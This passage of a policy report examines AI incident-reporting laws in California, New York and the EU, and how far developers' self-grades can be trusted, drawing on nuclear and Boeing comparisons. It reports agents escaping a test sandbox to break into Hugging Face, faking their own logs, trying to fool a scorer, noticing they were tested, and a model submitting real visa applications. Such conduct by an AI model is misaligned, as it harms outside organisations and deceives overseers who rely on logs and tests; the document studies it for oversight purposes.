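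Part of the case for release was that Astra was OpenAI's best-aligned model so far, but the evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The AI Security Institute simulated a hard cyber task with internet access apparently left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The model often considered whether it was in a simulation, so the institute could not tell how it would behave with real targets.

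To its credit, OpenAI included these unfavourable figures in Astra's system card, but its summary of the institute's findings does not compare Astra with earlier models. The institute published that comparison on 28 September and reported that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. It may have finished the comparison after the release. Apollo Research, another outside group, had three days to test Astra and saw little misbehaviour. It warned that this was not substantial evidence either way, because the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned.

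OpenAI may have under-graded a different model, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical, so the research model never received that grade. OpenAI's technical report said the incident showed that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and that the agents had found unknown flaws without anyone directing them. That description is very close to the second condition for Critical.

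There are reasonable arguments for the lower grade. Hundreds of agents had pooled their work and used far more computing power than customers get, and they relied partly on credentials that other people had left exposed. The framework's conditions describe what "the model" can do, so it is unclear how to grade many copies working together. OpenAI also stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, so a Critical grade after the incident would have changed little. But grading the model Critical before the incident would have required safeguards during development, when agents were already sharing messages and reaching the internet. The research model's test scores from May and June, and any grade OpenAI gave it then, would show whether the company had reason to act sooner.

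## When the law requires an AI incident to be reported

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define identically. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's emergency office concluded that the incident did not meet the definition. That conclusion depends on one clause, which leaves much to the developer's judgement.

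### The shared definition

California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
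- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

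The deception clause is the only one that can cover a near miss, because all the others require actual harm. For example, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt, however capable the model.

To address opponents' concerns, late amendments to California's SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators. New York then replaced the text of its RAISE Act with a version much closer to California's and cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

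| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that it did |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Report goes to | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
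| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer that decides an event was not a critical safety incident can conclude that the 15 days never began. New York's deadline is harder to avoid because, under the New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026), it also starts running once the developer knows facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A court could therefore find that a developer should have reported an event even though the developer had decided it was not an incident.

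The report gives the date, a brief description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Both states exempt developers' reports from their public records laws.

### The deception clause and the Hugging Face break-in

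Nobody was killed or injured in the break-in, so only the deception clause could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied that clause to the facts known in July 2026 and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Evidence that has come out since then strengthens the case on some points.

The clause first requires "deceptive techniques" against the developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might qualify, because they had evaded OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is deception in the ordinary sense, but the law doesn't define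 the term, so a developer could still argue that it requires an intention to mislead, which is very hard to establish in a model.

The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents defeated a control when they escaped the test environment, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deceptive. Faking logs is deceptive, but it subverts monitoring only if people or monitoring systems rely on those logs. The agents were also trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures ability and is not a safety control.

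KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law has an exception for tests that expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the wording better. The exception covers only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. But the developer knows best what a test was for, and it could describe the purpose broadly enough to include almost anything a model did.

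The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena note that better hacking ability increases the possible consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. Because the incident caused no injuries and limited financial loss, they thought it was far removed from a disaster that could kill dozens of people.

There is also a reasonable argument that the clause covers this incident. The definition of catastrophic risk names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the incident involved both. The clause also concerns increased risk, so the absence of injuries doesn't rule the incident out. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident showed agents could successfully attack well-protected systems. It is unclear how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material", or what it should be compared with. An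 incident may also reveal an existing danger without increasing it.

A developer's own severity grade could strongly affect whether it has to report an incident. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the law's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. If OpenAI had graded its research model Critical for cybersecurity, it would have struggled to argue that a real attack by that model showed no material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI never gave the model that grade, and nothing suggests that it withheld the grade to avoid a report. But a low grade can let a developer avoid both the report and the safeguards that a higher grade would require.

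All four conditions must also be met at once. If a developer's lawyers think each is 70% likely to be met, and treat them as independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The lawyers could honestly advise that no report is due, even though they think each condition is probably met.

Having to explain why an incident qualifies is another obstacle to reporting. To file under the deception clause, a company must state in writing that its model has demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Few companies would want to sign that a week or two after an incident, when they are still working out what happened. Arnold and Llerena object that regulators need reports to learn such things, so the law should not make developers establish them first.

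### California's answer

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The office also said in a statement to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

Excluding ordinary security breaches generally makes sense. AI companies suffer phishing and stolen passwords like any other company, and an office looking for signs of catastrophe doesn't need to hear about them. But at Hugging Face the models themselves carried out the attack, so this principle does little to explain why the law didn't require the incident to be reported.

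Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, when the strongest evidence of deception, the altered logs, was not yet public. His office's interpretation is not final, because the attorney general enforces the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack and could interpret the clause differently.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

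Outsiders can't easily resolve that doubt, because the reports are confidential. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, but a summary that lists no incidents could mean that none occurred or that developers judged none reportable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that it included no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

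State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, so nobody would have had to prove deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which the bill set at mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so people could still have disputed whether the break-in increased that risk.

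### Attempts to widen the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

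OpenAI may have had mixed motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who said such rules could protect established developers by raising costs for newer ones. He added that the safeguards might still be needed. A year earlier, OpenAI had used the same argument about costs against state rules.

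The request also addresses only part of the problem. SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use, and the standard report includes a line for recording this. The break-in was not reported to the state because it injured nobody and the deception clause was so demanding. Better monitoring would help a developer notice such an incident, but the developer would not have to report it unless legislators also changed the definition of a reportable incident.

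They have not done so. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

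SB 53's annual review may not help. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves more room to adapt, because it lets the new office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It is uncertain whether that power extends to events outside the statutory definition.

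The US federal government has moved faster, though without a statute. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

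The state laws would almost certainly not require a report of the visa episode, because the model hurt nobody and there is no sign that it deceived Anthropic. Anthropic deserves credit for telling the government anyway, but a government that relies on voluntary reports will hear little from companies that are reluctant to make them.

### Serious incidents under European law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

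- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition also requires harm, but much less than California's category for catastrophic risks does. One death can be enough, and the developer need not show that the incident has any bearing on the risk of a catastrophe.

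A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for an initial report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that these deadlines, like California's, vary with the severity of the incident.

| What the model led to | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
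| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The category for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case far better than anything in the American laws. Agents ran their own code on another company's servers and copied private files, and no one would need to decide whether they had meant to deceive OpenAI. A developer has five days to report after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

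Even so, the EU duty may not have applied. The Act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part, which makes an exemption harder to claim. Whether the incident was "serious" is also open to dispute. The uncertainty matters within Europe too, because OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local.

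OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. But even a small fine may be enough to get a company to report, because filing a short confidential report is much less of a burden than delaying a model.

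### Should near misses be reportable?

The best argument for a high threshold is that a low one would produce too many reports. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding work, its monitor found lesser misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol in about 10,550 tasks. Under a rule that covered every misleading act by a model, a small state office would receive more reports than it could read. The monitor raised only 73 flags for serious misbehaviour, a number the office could handle, although real use of a model involves far more tasks than this simulation did.

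A high threshold is also supposed to make duties clear. The categories based on injury largely do this, but the deception clause does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in comments on a proposed federal framework, points out that clear wording is hard to write. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

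Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on whether an incident is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. The proposals would treat three of the 2026 incidents differently:

| Incident | State laws now | OpenAI's wording, if it triggered a report | Arnold and Llerena's criteria |
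|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over an internal OpenAI service in early July | Probably not reportable | Arguable, because of "could" | Reportable |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed; California said no | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model submits visa applications to a live website | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |

Their criteria cover the most, but "unexpected" leaves a lot to the developer's judgment, much as "significant" does to that of reactor operators. A list of plainly observable events would leave less to argue about. The law could require a developer to report whenever a model reaches the internet from an environment meant to have no access, uses another organisation's systems without permission, or alters a log of its own actions. Staff could establish each event without deciding what the model intended or how close it came to causing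 a disaster. The list would miss dangers that nobody had foreseen, so the law would still need a general clause to cover them.

Legislators can set different rules for different incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They treat how much harm must have occurred as a separate design choice from whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and what the recipient does with the report. A state could therefore demand a full account of a serious attack within days and accept brief, periodic reports of near misses. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. The office would still have to sort the reports it received, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this sorting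 among the choices that California must make early.

On balance, the case for covering near misses is stronger. The American experience with reactors suggests that operators will report doubtful events when a report has few automatic consequences, as is true under SB 53. The high threshold spares developers only a light burden and leaves the state with almost no information until someone is hurt.

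The deadline also matters. OpenAI's responders traced agents' unauthorised activity to a hacking test on 27 June. If that had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 30 June, eight days before agents reached the internet again. California's 15-day deadline would have passed on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. An earlier report might not have stopped the attack, because SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to halt a test.

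Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after OpenAI's disclosure, other companies quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A confidential report to a state office would not have prompted that search unless the office had warned other companies. Matias and Zhang also argue that limiting reporting to frontier models is too narrow. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads from device to device. Developers of models below SB 53's computing threshold have no duty to report under that law.

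## How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

The state laws leave AI developers to judge most incidents themselves, so it matters how far anyone should trust those judgements. The nuclear cases can't settle this directly, because nothing that happened at a reactor proves anything about an AI company. They bear on AI only through an argument with four premises:

1. Companies that bear the cost of a bad grade sometimes hide the facts behind it or soften the grade.
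2. AI developers' grades carry comparable costs.
3. Outsiders can check those grades less well than inspectors can check a reactor.
4. Nuclear checks were stronger and still failed for years.

An AI developer's own grade deserves limited trust until someone independent has verified it. A low-risk grade from the company should reassure people less than the same grade from a tester who has the same data and no stake in the result.

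Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology address questions other than how companies assess their own products. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The first three deal largely with bombs, arms races and treaties. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. These objections are weaker against a comparison between nuclear companies and AI developers that assess their own products.

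Hatz found that writers on domestic regulation were fairly optimistic that AI rules could build on those for nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Hatz also concluded that an analogy can be useful even when the two fields differ a lot, for example as a warning about what fails. But the differences matter here because the argument above also includes the claim that AI developers resemble reactor operators in particular ways.

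### What a grade costs an AI developer

The nuclear cases show that companies sometimes hide or soften costly findings, and a few clear examples are enough to establish that. It is less certain that a poor grade for its own model would cost an AI developer as much as a bad safety finding costs a nuclear company.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that safety problems can delay an AI developer's work. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August. Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that the Hugging Face break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Still, OpenAI lost weeks, while the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was idle for two years and Hamaoka has been idle since 2011. A few weeks may matter more in a fast-moving industry, but nobody outside the company can quantify the loss.

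An AI developer can also change its own rules, whereas TEPCO could not rewrite Japan's technical standards when they became inconvenient. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argues in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. That may well be right, but a developer that can relax its own rule has less reason to give a false grade, and the grade protects the public less.

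The costs are therefore comparable only where a safety framework ties a grade to a delay, and only while the company keeps that rule.

### How much outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of the grades AI developers give their own models more easily than they can check a reactor's safety records. Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can try to make it misbehave, but the public can't inspect a reactor's cooling pipes. Outside checks are much weaker for unreleased models, internal monitoring and how staff respond to alerts.

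In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks, or about 120 hours if working full-time, attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. By comparison, the NRC used to spend about 2,000 hours a year inspecting a reactor site. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Testers working through an API would almost certainly have missed it.

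Unlike an NRC inspector, METR needs an invitation to investigate. OpenAI did not pay METR for its investigation of the break-in, though it supplied about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and it could remove any non-public information from the published report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting researchers in future affected some judgement calls in drafting. METR stands by its conclusions and says it noted anything important that OpenAI removed. A nuclear inspector would face the same pressure if the operator could refuse the next inspection.

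Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and say that current practice reaches the lowest at best. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Six American companies have since promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

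The checks on nuclear operators were stronger than those on AI developers, but officials often failed to use the access they had. Inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the clogged filters but did not investigate the cause, and Japan's regulator reviewed Hamaoka for years before it asked for the contractor's reports. The nuclear record is as much a reason to request original data early as to distrust companies.

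### Drift at Three Mile Island and Boeing

Other industries have also graded their own risks badly, often without lying. Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four conditions that let a safety standard slip:

- pressure to produce
- false comfort from past success
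- warnings that never reach the people who could act on them
- overseers who lose their independence

Barkett and colleagues use Challenger mainly to illustrate the first two. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators facing contradictory readings misjudged the reactor's state. Barkett and colleagues trace the accident to years in which staff dealt with small anomalies through informal workarounds, without reporting or analysing them.

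Boeing's case is the closest to AI self-grading. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down in rare conditions. During development, Boeing gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes, faulty sensor data made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

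Barkett and colleagues argue that all four conditions now exist together at AI developers, which also write the standards they apply. They conclude that a developer could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

The paper also acknowledges limits to its argument. The full evidence of drift appears only after a failure, so the paper cannot prove that drift is happening now. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but an AI model's failures are harder to define. AI developers also discuss their own dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

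However, they propose a partial test that does not require waiting for a disaster. Safety policies should change in response to new evidence about safety if developers are learning, and loosen in response to competition if they are drifting. The changes in 2026 include evidence of both. Anthropic justified dropping its pause commitment by citing what rivals might do, which fits drift. OpenAI tightened its controls in August after a break-in and worrying test results, which fits learning. Two changes at two companies are far too few to show which is happening.

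### The cases were scandals

The TEPCO, FENOC and Chubu cases are well documented because someone exposed them, so they can't show how often operators are dishonest. The same problem applies to the disasters that Barkett and colleagues use. Some evidence also favours the operators. For example, nearly all of those with the most vulnerable reactors met the NRC's 2001 deadline for inspecting their nozzles. Hatz notes that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone under other rules.

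This objection rules out any claim that AI developers usually misgrade their models. But the conclusion requires only a modest amount of under-grading. Suppose, for example, that developers test 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous enough for a high grade. Honest tests give 180 of these a high grade and miss 20, and all 800 harmless models get a low grade. Developers then lower some of the 180 high grades to low ones.

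| Share of dangerous results softened | Models graded low | Dangerous models among them | Chance that a low-graded model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 829 | 29 | 3.5% |
| 30% | 874 | 74 | 8.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A low grade still brings the risk below the 20% that applies to all the models, unless developers soften every dangerous result. But someone who sees only the grades cannot tell which row applies, and the risks in the first and third rows differ more than threefold. The scandals make it hard to believe that the share of dangerous results developers soften is always zero, though they cannot show whether it is 5% or 30%.

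A high grade is much easier to believe, because no harmless model in the example receives one. In practice, a developer might exaggerate a model's capabilities to advertise it, but would then have to accept the safeguards and delays that come with a high grade.

### Inferred intent and unclear wording

Two competent technicians who measure the same crack should get similar figures, but nobody can measure a model's intent that way. Investigators infer it from what the model did and from its written reasoning, and they can disagree. OpenAI said a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online, whereas METR thought the agents were mainly trying to trick the scorer.

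The contrast with reactors is smaller than it looks, because measurements settled few questions in the nuclear cases. Engineers could not tell from a crack's depth how fast it would grow, and staff at Davis-Besse could not tell from the amount of missing water where it had gone. Many AI grades don't depend on the model's intent, since testers can observe whether it breaks into a network. Where intent does matter, a developer can more easily choose a convenient interpretation, and critics will find it harder to prove that it did so dishonestly.

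AI developers could also object that disputes about their grades are usually about wording, not lies. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI's own framework required. In none of the AI cases described so far did a developer's staff falsify a record, so it would be unfair to liken them to the painted clamps at TEPCO. But a grade based on a convenient reading of an unclear rule can mislead people as badly as a false one. Outsiders are also most likely to notice disputes over wording, because they can read the published frameworks but would have no way to see a test result that staff had deleted.

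### Damaging facts that developers published

AI developers have volunteered facts that TEPCO would probably have hidden. OpenAI told the US government that it planned to delay Astra, and a White House official called this voluntary, according to Axios. Sabin notes that OpenAI also disclosed in its technical report that its agents had reached the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account on another service. Anthropic revealed that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations during tests, and that these incidents had at first gone undetected.

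This is evidence of candour, but the Hugging Face case is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. According to Forlini, Hugging Face published a detailed account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems, four weeks before OpenAI's technical report. Forlini also found that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

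A disclosure is stronger evidence of honesty if only the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic's disclosure may meet that test, if the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Even then, a developer that discloses one incident may not disclose the next. TEPCO reported some shroud cracks in 1994, then left out others it found at the next inspection.

### Licences that regulators can withdraw

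Unlike reactors, most AI models can run without a licence. OpenAI once called for governments to license powerful models, but CSIS finds that a consensus has since begun to form around published safety frameworks instead. Federal reviews of new frontier models are voluntary under President Trump's executive order, ArcaMax reported.

The EU comes closest to a licence that a regulator can withdraw. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission prepared to use its enforcement powers from August 2026, but its AI Office describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice". A recall would also do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded. According to Hatz's review, this problem has no direct nuclear equivalent.

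An AI developer with no licence to lose has less reason to hide bad news from a regulator, which is a good reason to expect less outright concealment than at TEPCO. But the lack of a licence also leaves the public more dependent on the developer's grade of its own model, because American officials have no licence to suspend if the grade is wrong. Even where a licence exists, it helps only if officials know the facts and are willing to act on them. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had the power to order a shutdown but shelved the order.

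### Where AI grades are less reliable

The tests used to grade AI models are less settled than weld inspection. ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, contained tasks that METR describes as impossible. Its makers included them unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw can be exploited. These broken tasks helped cause the misbehaviour that investigators later had to explain. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board.

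AI models also change faster than reactors. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI released it two days after confirming its Critical grade, so outside examiners had little time to dispute the grade or the safeguards before people began using the model.

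The largest difference is that an AI model can react to being tested, unlike a crack inspected with a probe. The agents in the ExploitGym runs read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to get around the check they expected. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face's systems did not improve their scores.

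METR found that agents had faked entries in more than 7% of the transcripts it examined. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no agent succeed in editing or deleting logs afterwards, but it could not rule this out.

### Where AI is easier to check

In 2007 TEPCO had to question people who had worked on old inspections about rigged tests, because the paper records looked normal. OpenAI, by contrast, could search its agents' stored reasoning and actions for behaviour that nobody had been looking for at the time. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run before the break-in. The nearest nuclear equivalent to these stored records is the videotape of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, which showed only part of the lid.

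Even these logs had gaps. METR says OpenAI asked it to study the period from 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than Fortune reported, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' message-board activity from 7 to 13 July.

METR also had far too much to read: about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. In one case, Sol described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

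AI tests are also easy to repeat. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, an examiner who runs it 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The examiner can then change one instruction and run the test again, whereas nobody can rerun a reactor's last two years with a cleaner lid. A developer can also give several examiners identical copies of a model at once, while a second look inside a reactor may require another shutdown. Repeated tests are useful only if the model behaves in them as it does in use.

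According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to have this kind of access after an incident, so that they can run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR read transcripts and interviewed staff at OpenAI but could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would repeat the behaviour.

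## Ways to make under-grading harder

When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it saw only the records that OpenAI agreed to provide. Outsiders who want to dispute a company's grade usually face this problem, because the company holds the evidence. Lawmakers could change that in several ways. Each would protect some of the five steps in a self-report (looking, recording, grading, reporting and acting), but each has a drawback.

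### Reports with few consequences

A law can require companies to report many kinds of event while attaching few automatic consequences to a report. The regulator can still order a repair or a pause, but only after reading the report and deciding that one is necessary. Employees then have less reason to under-grade an event, because filing a report doesn't itself delay a restart or a release. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can cover a wide range of AI incidents if the reporting requirements are light, and keep narrow definitions for more onerous duties. OpenAI has since asked Congress to require developers to give written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

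The arrangement works only if companies believe that an honest report won't automatically trigger a shutdown. If a regulator responded to each of the first ten honest reports with a shutdown, the eleventh company would conclude that reporting does trigger one.

Clear wording can limit the number of trivial reports that a low threshold might bring, as it did for the NRC's reports of lost emergency capability. Developers could also report minor events as a quarterly count and give details on request. Over-reporting is easier to correct than under-reporting, because an office that receives too many reports can see which ones it doesn't need.

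However, Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty gives developers a reason to assess less if they must report only what their risk assessments find and the law sets no minimum for those assessments. The law therefore also has to require specific tests and monitoring. These requirements are probably the most expensive part of this remedy, because monitoring takes a lot of computing power.

### Original results and a duty to keep them

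A regulator can ask for original results instead of the company's summary and require the company to keep its records for a set number of years. An AI developer would have to keep records of every run of a dangerous-capability test, including unpublished runs, along with its security alerts and the reasons staff gave for each severity grade. This protects the recording step and lets another expert redo the grading.

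METR's investigation shows that what investigators learn depends heavily on who selects the records. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report after the return visits. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant the first selection to mislead, but the investigators would have understood less if they had stopped there.

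METR also tested whether its set of transcripts was complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A regulator could do the same wherever a company keeps two separate records of the same events. For example, Brundage and colleagues propose showing auditors how a company allocated its computing power, which might reveal test runs missing from the company's list.

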